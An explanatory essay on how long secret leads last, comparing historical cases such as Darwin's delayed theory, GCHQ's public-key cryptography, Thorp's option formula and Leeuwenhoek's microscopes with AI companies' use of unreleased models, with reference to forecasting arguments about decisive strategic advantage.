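# Unpublished theories and unreleased AI models: what private use changes about a secret lead

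## The comparison and the argument built on it

A private lead is the period in which one party has a result, method or tool that its rivals lack and have not seen. Scientists have often held such leads by keeping discoveries to themselves, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now do the same with models. People who forecast AI disagree about how useful the older cases are as a guide to the newer ones. Their answers affect how long they expect a company to keep a secret lead and how much they expect it to get done in that time.

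Charles Darwin sketched his theory of natural selection in 1842 but still hadn't published it when the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the same theory. On 18 June 1858, Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell, "All my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed". Thirteen days later, the Linnean Society of London heard both men's work in the joint *Darwin and Wallace papers*.

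In early December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had at least three unreleased models. They appear as points dated August, September and November on charts that Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that by then an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

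The argument about secret leads in AI starts by comparing what Darwin could do with his unpublished theory and what Anthropic could do with its unreleased AI model before anyone else caught up.

### Priority, unreleased models and base rates

Darwin feared losing priority, the recognition for making a discovery first. Scientists normally secure priority by publishing, so a scientist who waits risks someone else making the same discovery independently. Sociologists call this a multiple discovery, or a "multiple", whether the discoveries happen at nearly the same time or years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples in 1922. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1963) put the number of recorded multiples in the thousands. He also thought that competition for priority explained much of scientists'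 behaviour. Science rewards originality so heavily that researchers hide their early work from competitors, then rush out premature papers to claim priority.

In the AI case, a developer holds a trained model, which is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An unreleased model is one that its developer can run but that the public and rivals cannot use. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own system for its own work, before release or instead of it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found little public evidence of how long this phase lasts. OpenAI had its GPT-4 model available internally for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024.

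In forecasting, a base rate is how often, or for how long, something happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. Most of the disagreement is usually about which class to use. Darwin belongs in the class "theories that their authors kept back", where he contributes a lead of sixteen years, counting from the 1842 sketch, but not in the class "tools that their owners used in secret". To estimate how long a company can stay ahead with an unreleased model, a forecaster has to decide which of these classes the model resembles, and the historical record does not settle that choice.

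### What a developer can withhold

The term "secret model" conflates three things that a company can withhold separately: the finished model, the methods used to make it, and the fact that it exists.

If a company doesn't release a model, nobody outside the company can query it, let alone copy its weights. The methods used to build the model are a separate asset, which includes the choice of training data, the training procedure and the many small tricks that make a large training run work. People in the field call undisclosed methods algorithmic secrets, and an employee can carry them out of the building in their head. A rival that knows the model exists, and roughly how good it is, learns what is possible and how far behind it is, but not how to catch up.

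Companies have made these choices case by case. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model able to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it didn't release the model for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats this case as typical. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic responded with similar information in Kaplan's charts. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan released model weights, and a loss curve falls far short of instructions for building a model.

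Anthropic made much the same distinction when it gave an outside evaluator access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". Outsiders therefore learned something about how fast the work was going, but little about how it was done.

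The three can also leak separately. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and stole methods, specifically information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anyone who used that access could have run the models without learning how to build one.

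Darwin could not explain natural selection to someone without giving them the theory. He had explained it to Lyell, and about a year before Wallace's manuscript arrived he had sent a short sketch to the American botanist Asa Gray, as he reminded Lyell on 25 June 1858. Both men then knew the gist of the theory, and Darwin kept his lead because neither was a rival. A company, by contrast, can publish a proof that its model produced without releasing the model, although rivals can still learn something about the model by training their own on whatever outputs they obtain.

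### The argument in five steps

The argument is against the view that no AI project will get far ahead of the rest. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases this view as he had often heard it: innovations spread through trade and theft, so there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader. The history of multiple discovery appears to support this view. If other people rediscover even a recluse's unpublished findings, they should also rediscover a company's secrets.

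1. Private leads in science usually ended soon, because somebody else made the discovery or because its holder published it.
2. A scientist gained little from a theory while it stayed unpublished, and so gained little by waiting.
3. A developer gains from an unreleased model by using it, including in the research that produces the next model.
4. The developer therefore has less reason to disclose than the scientist had, and its lead can feed itself.
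5. Base rates taken from unpublished theories therefore understate how long private leads in AI last, or how much they matter.

Each step makes a factual claim, and the claims need different kinds of evidence.

Merton's view partly supports **Step 1**. He thought discoveries became virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators had turned to the problem. His boldest version, from 1961, was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates the idea with Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until others rediscovered them. But such examples do not show that rediscovery comes soon. Darwin's sixteen years are a poor example of a short private lead, and a list of multiples gives no durations. Supporting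 the step requires the dates when the first and second person had each result. It also requires the cases in which no second person ever reached the result, which by their nature seldom appear in such a list.

Merton also noted that historians know which scientists made a given discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if the number of people looking falls far enough, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" within a given period. This matters for AI because few organisations can afford to train the largest models. In a recent case reported by Scientific American, however, two groups of researchers put the same question about quantum cryptography to the same AI model, through different workflows, and reached the result at almost the same time. Shared tools seem likely to make rediscovery faster, but this does not mean it will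 be fast when only one party has the tool.

To test **step 2**, we need to find out whether people who held unpublished theories used them in the meantime to make further discoveries, earn money, or win arguments they would otherwise have lost. Darwin's letter to Lyell is evidence on both sides. He wrote that his originality was gone but that his book would not lose its value, "as all the labour consists in the application of the theory". He had been able to build on the idea in private, and Wallace's manuscript took none of that work away. The step also assumes that people who gain little by waiting will not wait long, but Darwin waited anyway. If scientists kept theories back for reasons unrelated to gain, such as caution or a wish to finish a book, then the amount they stood to gain predicts the length of the delay less well than the argument requires.

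**Step 3** is the most measurable of the five, at least for someone inside the companies. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers' labour is the most attractive for a frontier AI company to automate because it is the scarcest and most valuable labour the company buys. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their own next versions, and offered to report what share of its AI research AI itself performs. That share is useful to know, but it doesn't measure speed, because AI could do nearly all the coding at a company whose progress depends on how many large experiments its computers can run. The overall speed-up would not quite measure the private advantage either. If a rival can rent a model almost as good, it gets almost the same help, and only the difference is private.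 A company could estimate that difference by comparing a research team using the unreleased model with a similar team using the best model available to outsiders.

**Step 4** contains two claims, the first being that companies have a motive to keep their models to themselves. AI Frontiers asks, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?", and cites a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back on outside access for the same reason. But selling access brings in money, and a company that forgoes the income may fall behind one that does not. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* includes this among the factors that shorten a lead ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world).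 Release dates would help show which pressure is stronger. If the motive to withhold models is as strong as the argument assumes, the time between first internal use and release should grow as models become more useful for research.

The other claim, that a lead can make itself grow, rests on a simple model. Kokotajlo imagines several projects, each producing innovations at its own rate and deciding whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use the public innovations plus its own hoard. If the leader adds twelve innovations a year to its hoard and the runner-up adds ten, the gap widens by two a year. This holds even if the other projects together produce far more than twelve, because they can't use one another's hoards either. If each project's rate also rises with the number of innovations it can use, the gap widens faster every year. The model leaves out the ways private innovations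 become public, and Kokotajlo names three: leaks, spies, and selling a product that others can copy. Whether a real lead grows depends on how those losses compare with the gains, so the relevant evidence would be measurements of the gap between developers over several years and some estimate of how quickly secrets get out.

### "Lasts longer" and "matters more"

**Step 5** concludes that a private lead lasts longer or matters more, and either claim could be true without the other. A lead lasts longer if more time passes before a rival can do what the leader can do now. How much it matters depends on what the leader accomplishes, or becomes able to do, in that time.

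Suppose two leads each last six months. In one, the holder's research proceeds at its ordinary pace. In the other, an unreleased model doubles that pace, so the holder completes a year's work and the lead is worth much more. A long lead can also be worth little. Findings that Cavendish never published stayed hidden until after his death, but the secrecy probably gave him little power over anyone.

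Much of Kokotajlo's own case rests on how much a lead matters rather than how long it lasts. He supposes that progress runs ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution while leaks and spying increase only a little. On those assumptions, a three-year lead matters as much as a lead of 30 to 300 years would have in the industrial era. The calculation does not require leads to last longer than they do today.

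The two conclusions also depend on different steps. If step 3 is right, and the model gives its owner help that rivals cannot get elsewhere, then a private lead matters more even if it ends on the usual date. Showing that it lasts longer requires step 4 as well, and the extra secrecy and speed must outweigh everything that helps a follower. A test of duration should count from the developer's first use of the model, because counting from its release would miss the private period, and should end when a rival has a model as good. A test of importance should examine what the developer produced between those two dates, and how much of it a competent rival could have produced with the tools then on sale.

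## How much power an unpublished theory gives its holder

According to step 2 of the argument, a scientist gains little from a theory while it stays unpublished. Economists and sociologists have given good reasons to expect this, and Britain's secret discovery of public-key cryptography is consistent with it, since the government had the idea for six years and hardly used it. Other holders gained more. In the late 1960s a mathematician in California traded on an option-pricing formula that later made two other people famous. In the 1970s IBM and the American National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a code-breaking method that academics did not publish until about 1990, and IBM used it to design a stronger cipher. All of these holders had ideas rather than machines, but they differed in what they already had for putting the ideas to use.

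### Why silence usually pays badly

University scientists depend on recognition, and nobody can recognise a discovery they have not heard of. In a 1957 address on priority disputes, Merton argued that credit is almost the only property a scientist keeps in a discovery. Scientists get that credit by disclosing their work, so Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) describe the rule of priority as an incentive scheme for disclosure.

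That reasoning depends on the holder's line of work. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) distinguish scientists, who add to a public stock of knowledge, from technologists, who care about the private income from discoveries and inventions. Either group could hold the same theorem. A professor who wants credit for being first gains little by keeping it secret, but a hedge fund or an intelligence agency may not want the credit.

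A theory also does nothing until someone applies it. Darwin told Lyell that all the labour lay in the application, and while he kept natural selection largely to himself, he did most of that labour. He could use the theory only as fast as he could read, breed pigeons, dissect barnacles and write. To get more help applying it, he would have had to tell more people about it. This limits an idea less if somebody can write it into a computer program, because the computer can then apply it.

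The holder could try to sell the theory instead, but *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why information is hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. Even if the seller finds a way around it, any one buyer can then destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Patents help with some inventions, but nobody can patent a theory like natural selection, and Arrow doubted that any legal protection could make something so intangible fully ownable.

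The owner can still use the information privately, which Arrow called the only effective monopoly. But Arrow saw two problems with this. The owner "may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others", and using information productively tends to reveal at least part of it. Both problems matter for the cases below because they shift the question from what the owner knows to what the owner can do with it.

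A trained model avoids much of this trouble. Arrow's paradox assumes that a seller can't show the goods without handing them over, but customers can query a model, check its answers and decide what the service is worth without receiving the weights. A model that customers can query is no longer strictly unreleased, but the developer can also keep it in-house and sell only finished work, such as software or a chip design. The developer can run many copies at once if it has the computing power, so the work isn't limited by one person's time. Rivals can still train on any outputs they obtain, so the protection is incomplete.

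### Six years ahead at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces needed vast numbers of keys, which were hard to manage, as James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ that made codes for the government. Like everyone else, he took it as obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone that described a way for the recipient of a phone call to add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the callers never agreed on a key. This works because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

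Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary written messages could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that in principle they could. His proof treats a cipher as three enormous look-up tables. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* together in the second table and sends back the result, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* and *k* together in the third table to get *p*. If the tables are large and jumbled enough, an eavesdropper who has all three and sees both *x* and *z* can't recover the message without *k*, which the recipient never sends.

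No one could build tables of that size, and Ellis considered his own number theory too weak to find a practical substitute. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ from an unfinished doctorate in number theory. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and transmits the remainder. If the primes are 5 and 7, *N* is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18, the remainder on dividing 2³⁵ by 35. The recipient, who knows both primes, can work out which powers undo this, here the fifth when dividing by 7 and the third when dividing by 5. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 and 18³ by 5 leaves a remainder of 2 each time, which is the message. An eavesdropper would first have to split *N* into its primes, which is easy for 35 but very hard when the primes are large enough.

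Williamson (1974), a third member of the group, then proposed a different method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. It also relied on raising numbers to secret powers, and he later simplified it. In the simpler version, each side raises an agreed number to its own secret power and sends the other the result. Each then raises the number it receives to its own secret power, and both get the same large number, which they can use as a key.

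Academics in the United States reached all of these results independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and then the key exchange. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the RSA cipher, named for their initials. Ellis described Cocks's method as a special case of RSA.

| Result | Paper inside GCHQ | Open paper | Lead |
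|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages are possible without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6 years 5 months |
| A practical cipher based on factorising | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | about 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 3 months |

The last lead was longer than the table suggests, because Williamson wrote up the key exchange well after he thought of it.

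GCHQ had an interest in claiming these dates, and when it did so in 1997, it published only retyped copies of the papers. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, reported that the historian Judith Field found this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The dates have held up since. GCHQ later posted scans of early papers, and a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange who compared them with the retyped versions found differences in formatting and a few typing errors. An American official had also cited Williamson's 1974 paper in an internal memo of October 1976, more than twenty years before anyone outside the agencies had reason to argue about priority.

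GCHQ did very little with its lead. It shared the idea with allied agencies and thought seriously about how to use it, but decided that it would cost too much, as Cocks recalled in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. He thought the decision was correct at the time. The aim was to save money on distributing keys, but raising very long numbers to very long powers in the 1970s would have required expensive special-purpose hardware and still been slow.

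Campbell gives more weight to the secrecy. In his 1976 paper Williamson admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He had no proof that the method was secure and wanted help from someone who knew more number theory. He could ask only people with the right clearance, while an academic could have asked the best specialists anywhere. Campbell concludes that the group never understood the significance of what it had.

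That goes a little too far, because the agency had not forgotten non-secret encryption. In an internal note of December 1977, quoted on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis wrote that it was by then being considered for possible applications. Nearly eight years had passed since his proof, though, and the open papers were already out. Cocks admits that he did not foresee where technology would go. The two explanations also reinforce each other, since an agency that isn't sure a cipher is secure will be even less willing to pay for the hardware.

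Once the idea was public, it reached people who had a use for it. A designer of American systems for verifying arms-control treaties told Campbell that he read about digital signatures in Scientific American and started work immediately. A digital signature proves who sent a message and uses the same mathematics. By 1986 the RSA algorithm was running in monitoring boxes around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Computers had also improved a great deal by then, so openness was not the only reason. But inside GCHQ, the theory could be used only in ways that a handful of cleared people could think of and afford.

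This account leaves out one gain, which is that a secret can benefit its holder by keeping other people from doing something. Ellis wrote that most scientists want to publish because a result realises its value by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least. His proof assumes that the eavesdropper already has the tables, so GCHQ didn't need to hide the method to protect anyone who used it. Hiding it could help only by keeping good encryption from people whose messages GCHQ and the NSA wanted to read.

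The NSA clearly valued this. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* quotes a 1979 article in which Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried that public-key methods would make commercial devices more secure and the work of the agency's analysts harder. But the benefit before 1976 was probably modest, because the scheme was too slow and expensive for GCHQ to run on the computers of the time, and would have been for most of its targets too.

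Rediscovery ended GCHQ's lead, and the people who held it misjudged how close other researchers were. In July 1976, a month after Diffie and Hellman presented the bare concept, Ellis wrote that they had little idea how to make it work. According to Bomgardner, they had found a way a month later. In October an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, concluded in a memo that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer". Cocks learned from Scientific American that others had found his cipher. GCHQ kept quiet about its own discoveries until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's proof, but its lead lasted closer to six and a half years.

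Kibler expected the agencies' advantage to erode as others found ideas previously known "(as we suppose) only to us". As his parenthesis suggests, the holder of a secret theory also can't tell whether anyone else has it, so the lead is hard to plan around.

### Thorp's formula

Edward Thorp, a mathematics professor, worked out how to beat casinos at blackjack by counting cards. He published that method, partly because he felt obliged to as an academic, but he treated his next discovery very differently.

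In 1965 he became interested in warrants, which give their owner the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. In 1967, as he recalled in the Journal of Investment Consulting's *Putting the Cards on the Table* (2011), he asked himself what a warrant would be worth if investors were indifferent to risk. The answer was the equation now called the Black–Scholes model. It calculates a fair value from inputs such as the share price, the fixed price, the time left and how much the share price fluctuates. Someone who knows the fair value can buy underpriced warrants or sell overpriced ones, and offset most of the risk by taking the opposite position in the shares.

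Thorp began using the formula to invest for people around his university, and in 1969 he and a partner started a hedge fund. At the fund, he felt an obligation to his investors to keep the formula secret, and only he and a few employees knew it. Physics World quotes him as saying that he had "no chance" of recognition for it anyway, because he did not belong to the academic community of economists. He therefore had little recognition to gain by publishing, and by keeping quiet he kept an edge that, as he put it, no one else seemed to have.

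Private use also taught Thorp things that the theory alone did not contain, because he was fitting it to the market he traded in. When Fischer Black sent him an advance copy of the paper that Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, Thorp plotted their formula, and the curve didn't match his own. He realised that he had three formulas. Two of them allowed for a restriction that applied before 1973, when he could not use the money he raised by selling short (selling borrowed securities). The third was the Black–Scholes version, which applied once the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973 and the restriction ended.

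Thorp's private formula gave him a real edge, but how much money he made from it is uncertain. His fund ran until 1988, fifteen years after the formula became public, so it can't have depended on that secret alone. The market was also small at first, so Thorp had little to trade when his competition was perhaps weakest. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, calls the derivatives market of 1970 tiny; by the end of 2002, outstanding contracts totaled $165.6 trillion.

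The lead lasted about six years, and Thorp helped to end it. In 1967 he and Sheen Kassouf published *Beat the Market*, which explained how to hedge warrants with shares. Black wrote to Thorp that he and Scholes had taken the book's hedging idea one step further, which was the step Thorp had kept to himself. Thorp wrote up all three of his formulas within two or three months of receiving their paper, "knowing that this was no secret any more".

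Thorp soon had another secret, a way to value American puts, but it earned him nothing on the market he had built it for. The Chicago exchange planned to introduce these puts in 1974. They are options to sell a share at a fixed price at any time before they expire, and in general no neat formula gives their value. Thorp programmed a solution in about an hour. In late 1974 or early 1975 he took the curves it produced to a dinner with Black, meaning to explain them. When Black started to tell him how hard the problem was and that nobody had solved it, Thorp put his papers back in his briefcase and listened.

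Thorp kept that lead for two or three years. But the exchange delayed the new options until about 1977, and by then academics had published their own solutions. During the delay, Thorp had the same skills, computers and investors as before, and his secret was still good, but he couldn't use it because the exchange didn't yet list the options it applied to.

### A secret attack that shaped a cipher

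Differential cryptanalysis is a less clear case, because one of its two holders was the NSA, and what the NSA gained from it remains largely unknown. To break a cipher with this method, an attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and studies how the difference carries through to the encrypted versions. If some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than expected by chance, they reveal information about the key.

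IBM's engineers knew of the attack by 1974, while they were designing what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the American government adopted in 1977. One of them, Don Coppersmith, described this history twenty years later. The team chose the cipher's internal substitution tables so that differences would not carry through in a way an attacker could exploit. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for those choices secret, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

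Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990 and found that DES resisted it far better than several other ciphers did. Coppersmith confirmed only afterward that IBM had already known about it. IBM's lead had lasted about sixteen years, as long as Darwin's, and like Darwin's it ended with an independent discovery.

IBM clearly gained a sounder cipher, and applying the knowledge took little effort because the designers needed it only while choosing the tables. The NSA may have gained much more by attacking other people's ciphers. It already had analysts, computers and intercepted messages, so it had nearly everything the attack required. There is no public record of whether it used the method this way, or against whom.

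This history also qualifies Arrow's remark that productive use reveals information. Millions of people could inspect the tables in DES. Critics suspected that the NSA had tampered with the cipher, and Diffie and others clashed with the agency over the cipher's security. But the tables contained only the result of the secret knowledge, and outsiders took more than a decade to work out the reasoning behind it.

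### What the holder already has

These cases differ in what the economist David Teece called complementary assets, the other things an innovation needs to earn money, such as manufacturing, distribution and service. *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) used them to explain why innovators so often lose out to imitators. One of its examples was the British company EMI, which developed the CT scanner and then lost the market to better-placed competitors. Teece was writing about products that rivals could see and copy. The owner of a secret has no imitators for a while, but still needs complementary assets to use the idea.

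Step 2 therefore needs revising. A private idea gives its holder power in proportion to the complementary assets the holder already has. Darwin had specimens, correspondents and enough money to work without a salary. These helped him write a better book about natural selection, but they gave him few other ways to use the theory. GCHQ had a large communications network that could have used public-key cryptography, but it lacked affordable computing. Thorp had investors' capital, computers and a market in mispriced warrants, and IBM had a cipher in development.

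Arrow provides some support for the phrase "in proportion". He noted that the use of information about production need not depend on the rate of production. A firm needs to learn a better process only once, whether it makes a thousand units or a million, so the same secret is worth far more to the larger firm. Likewise, a trader with ten times the capital can bet ten times as much on the same formula, at least until the bets are large enough to move prices.

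The proportion is only a loose description, though. Thorp's American puts show that the assets combine more like factors in a product than terms in a sum. He had almost everything he needed, but without a market the secret was worth close to nothing. GCHQ was in a similar position with hardware. A forecaster estimating how much power a secret gives should therefore look for what its holder most lacks.

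The known cases probably understate how often people benefit from keeping knowledge private. Historians hear about scientists who lose priority because those scientists have reason to complain, while a trader or an agency that profits from a secret has good reason to stay quiet, even after the lead has ended. Thorp gave interviews about his formula, but anyone who found it earlier and kept trading quietly would not appear in this history.

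The amended step 2 separates knowledge that its holder can easily apply in private from knowledge that its holder can't, rather than theories from models. Theories fall into both groups, and models can too. Once Thorp had programmed his formula, he could price one warrant after another with little extra work, which is close to how a company uses an unreleased model. Someone with a copy of a large model's weights but no computing power to run it would be in much the same position as Cocks in 1973, who had a working method but lacked the means to use it.

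A large AI company is at the favourable end of this range because it normally has the computers to run whatever it has just trained. This supports the contrast with Darwin, but it doesn't justify setting aside the whole record of secret discoveries, since some of the people in that record could also use what they knew straight away, whether it was a formula, a method of attack or an instrument.

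## Instruments and processes that were used in secret

Someone with a private instrument gets results every time he uses it, and he can publish or sell them without showing anyone the instrument. A chemical firm can likewise sell a dye for years while keeping the process for making it secret. An unreleased model seems to belong with these tools, because its developer can publish or sell its output without releasing the model.

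If that is right, forecasters should take their base rates from secret tools instead of unpublished theories. But the record of secret tools is patchy and shows no single typical length of lead. Even for one instrument, the lead can be counted as about a year or as more than a century, depending on what one includes.

### Leeuwenhoek's microscopes

Antoni van Leeuwenhoek was a cloth merchant in Delft who made microscopes for his own use. Each had one tiny, nearly spherical lens between two metal plates, and the smaller such a lens is, the more it magnifies. According to Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Tiny lenses*, the best two-lens microscopes of the 1600s magnified twenty to thirty times and could show details down to about eight microns (thousandths of a millimetre). His strongest surviving microscope magnifies 266 times and resolves details little more than one micron across, enough to see many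 bacteria.

Leeuwenhoek first told the Royal Society in London about "little animalcules" in lake water in September 1674. In a letter of 9 October 1676, he described them in rainwater, well water, seawater and water with pepper in it. He added that his method for seeing the very smallest ones was something "I do not impart to others".

Leeuwenhoek was less secretive than his reputation suggests. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Secrets* points out that he showed his ordinary microscopes to visitors all the time. In March 1677 he described a visitor who had marvelled at a thousand animals in a speck of water. Leeuwenhoek had told the man that it also held much smaller kinds, which he himself could see only "by other glasses and other methods". Thomas Molyneux, who visited on the Royal Society's behalf in 1685, heard about a better sort of microscope that only Leeuwenhoek had ever looked through, but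 Leeuwenhoek wouldn't let him see one.

Leeuwenhoek published what he saw and got the credit for it, but kept his best methods to himself. Darwin could not have done the same with natural selection. The Royal Society elected Leeuwenhoek a Fellow in 1680 and eventually published 112 of his letters, more than it has published by anyone else (Lane, 2015, *The unseen world*).

Leeuwenhoek lost some credibility by keeping his method secret. The Royal Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, asked for the method so that others could confirm the observations. Leeuwenhoek refused and instead sent testimonies from eight respectable witnesses, including a minister and a notary. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens suspected that Leeuwenhoek was seeing illusions. A company with an unreleased model can establish credibility more easily when outsiders can check the output without using the model, as mathematicians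 can with a proof.

Other people also learned from his reports what to look for. The Society asked the botanist Nehemiah Grew to reproduce the observations, and Grew failed. Robert Hooke, the Society's leading microscopist, then saw the animals on his third attempt. He described them to Leeuwenhoek on 1 December 1677, less than fourteen months after the October letter. On 14 March 1678 Hooke showed the Society how he had made his lens by melting a thread of glass until it formed a small globule. He published his methods the same year.

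Hooke ended Leeuwenhoek's monopoly on seeing microbes a little over three years after Leeuwenhoek's first report, and just over one year after the detailed one. He did it without learning the secret method, but he knew that microbes existed, roughly how small they were, and that pepper water was a good place to look. An AI developer gives its rivals similar help when it publishes a result from an unreleased model.

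Hooke also had a method for making the lens, which he had published himself. *Micrographia*, his popular book of 1665, explained how to draw glass into threads and melt the ends into globules. Leeuwenhoek may have used this method too. In 2021 Tiemen Cocquyt and colleagues examined some of his microscopes with neutron tomography, which images an object's interior with a beam of neutrons, so they could study the lenses without taking the instruments apart. They found that Leeuwenhoek had ground and polished a weaker lens but had made the lens of the very strong microscope at Utrecht University in a flame, much as Hooke had described (Robertson 2023, *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*).

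The team argued that Leeuwenhoek was secretive because he wanted to hide his debt to Hooke. That is a guess about his motives, although Lane thinks Leeuwenhoek had almost certainly seen *Micrographia* on a visit to London in the late 1660s. If the team is right, Leeuwenhoek made at least one of his best lenses with a published technique.

Nobody surpassed Leeuwenhoek's lenses for more than 150 years. Much of this was due to his skill. A single tiny lens has to sit almost against both the specimen and the eye, and Hooke found such microscopes "offensive to my eye". He preferred instruments with two lenses, though he admitted that a single lens gave a clearer picture. Leeuwenhoek put up with the discomfort for fifty years and made at least 500 microscopes. In 1699 he wrote that he had been grinding his lenses "still better and better" and mounting them better too.

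In the same letter he said that he had made extremely small lenses for almost forty years but seldom used them, because larger ones were better for making first discoveries. This weakens the case for crediting his discoveries to the microscopes that nobody else saw. He may have owed more to years of practice with the kind he showed to visitors. If so, part of his advantage was skill, which a rival could not have got by stealing a microscope.

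Leeuwenhoek also had few rivals after the 1670s. In a lecture of 1692, quoted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, Hooke complained that serious microscopy was "reduced almost to a single votary", meaning Leeuwenhoek. Other people thought the subject was exhausted, or that there was no money in it. Leeuwenhoek gave the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz a similar explanation, writing that his discoveries had inspired many students at Leiden but that nothing had come of it, because lens grinding brought them neither money nor a reputation.

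AI developers can't expect their rivals to lose interest like this. The 150 years are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lead will last, since for much of that time hardly anyone was trying to catch up. Hooke's fourteen months are more relevant because he was an expert who badly wanted to match a result he knew somebody had achieved. But in that time he matched only the observation, not Leeuwenhoek's skill. He also needed only glass and a lamp, whereas an AI company may need a new training run.

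### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of Protestant refugees from France, practised midwifery in England for several generations. They had obstetric forceps, which other practitioners lacked. The tool has two curved blades that grip a baby's head during a difficult labour. When a baby was stuck, other practitioners often pulled it out with hooks, which killed it if it was still alive. The forceps could save some of these babies. Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, probably invented them, and the family kept them secret for over a hundred years, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*.

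A practitioner could hide an instrument while using it on clients because they were paying for a delivery and did not need to know how the instrument worked. A woman in labour could hardly inspect it, and the practitioner took it away with him afterwards.

Popular accounts make the secrecy far more theatrical. *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025), for example, describes the Chamberlens arriving with a large carved box, blindfolding the patient and having their assistants ring bells to cover the noise. These details are doubtful, because the history blogger Beach Combing could not find them in James Aveling's detailed 1882 study or in anything written before 1950 (*The Male Midwives Called Peter and the Empty Box Trick*, 2017). The family did have to be careful, though, because the forceps were so simple that a glimpse could have given the design away.

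The Chamberlens were open about having a secret. In 1672 Hugh Chamberlen the Elder published a translation of a textbook by François Mauriceau, the leading French obstetrician, and used the preface to advertise the family's method without explaining it. He then built up a large practice and made a fortune, according to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*. An AI company could likewise advertise and profit from an unreleased model without explaining how it works.

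The Chamberlens, however, could attend only a limited number of births. Training more practitioners would have brought in more money, but each of them could have given the secret away or set up in competition. The family mostly passed it from father to son. A developer doesn't face this trade-off when it runs more copies of its model.

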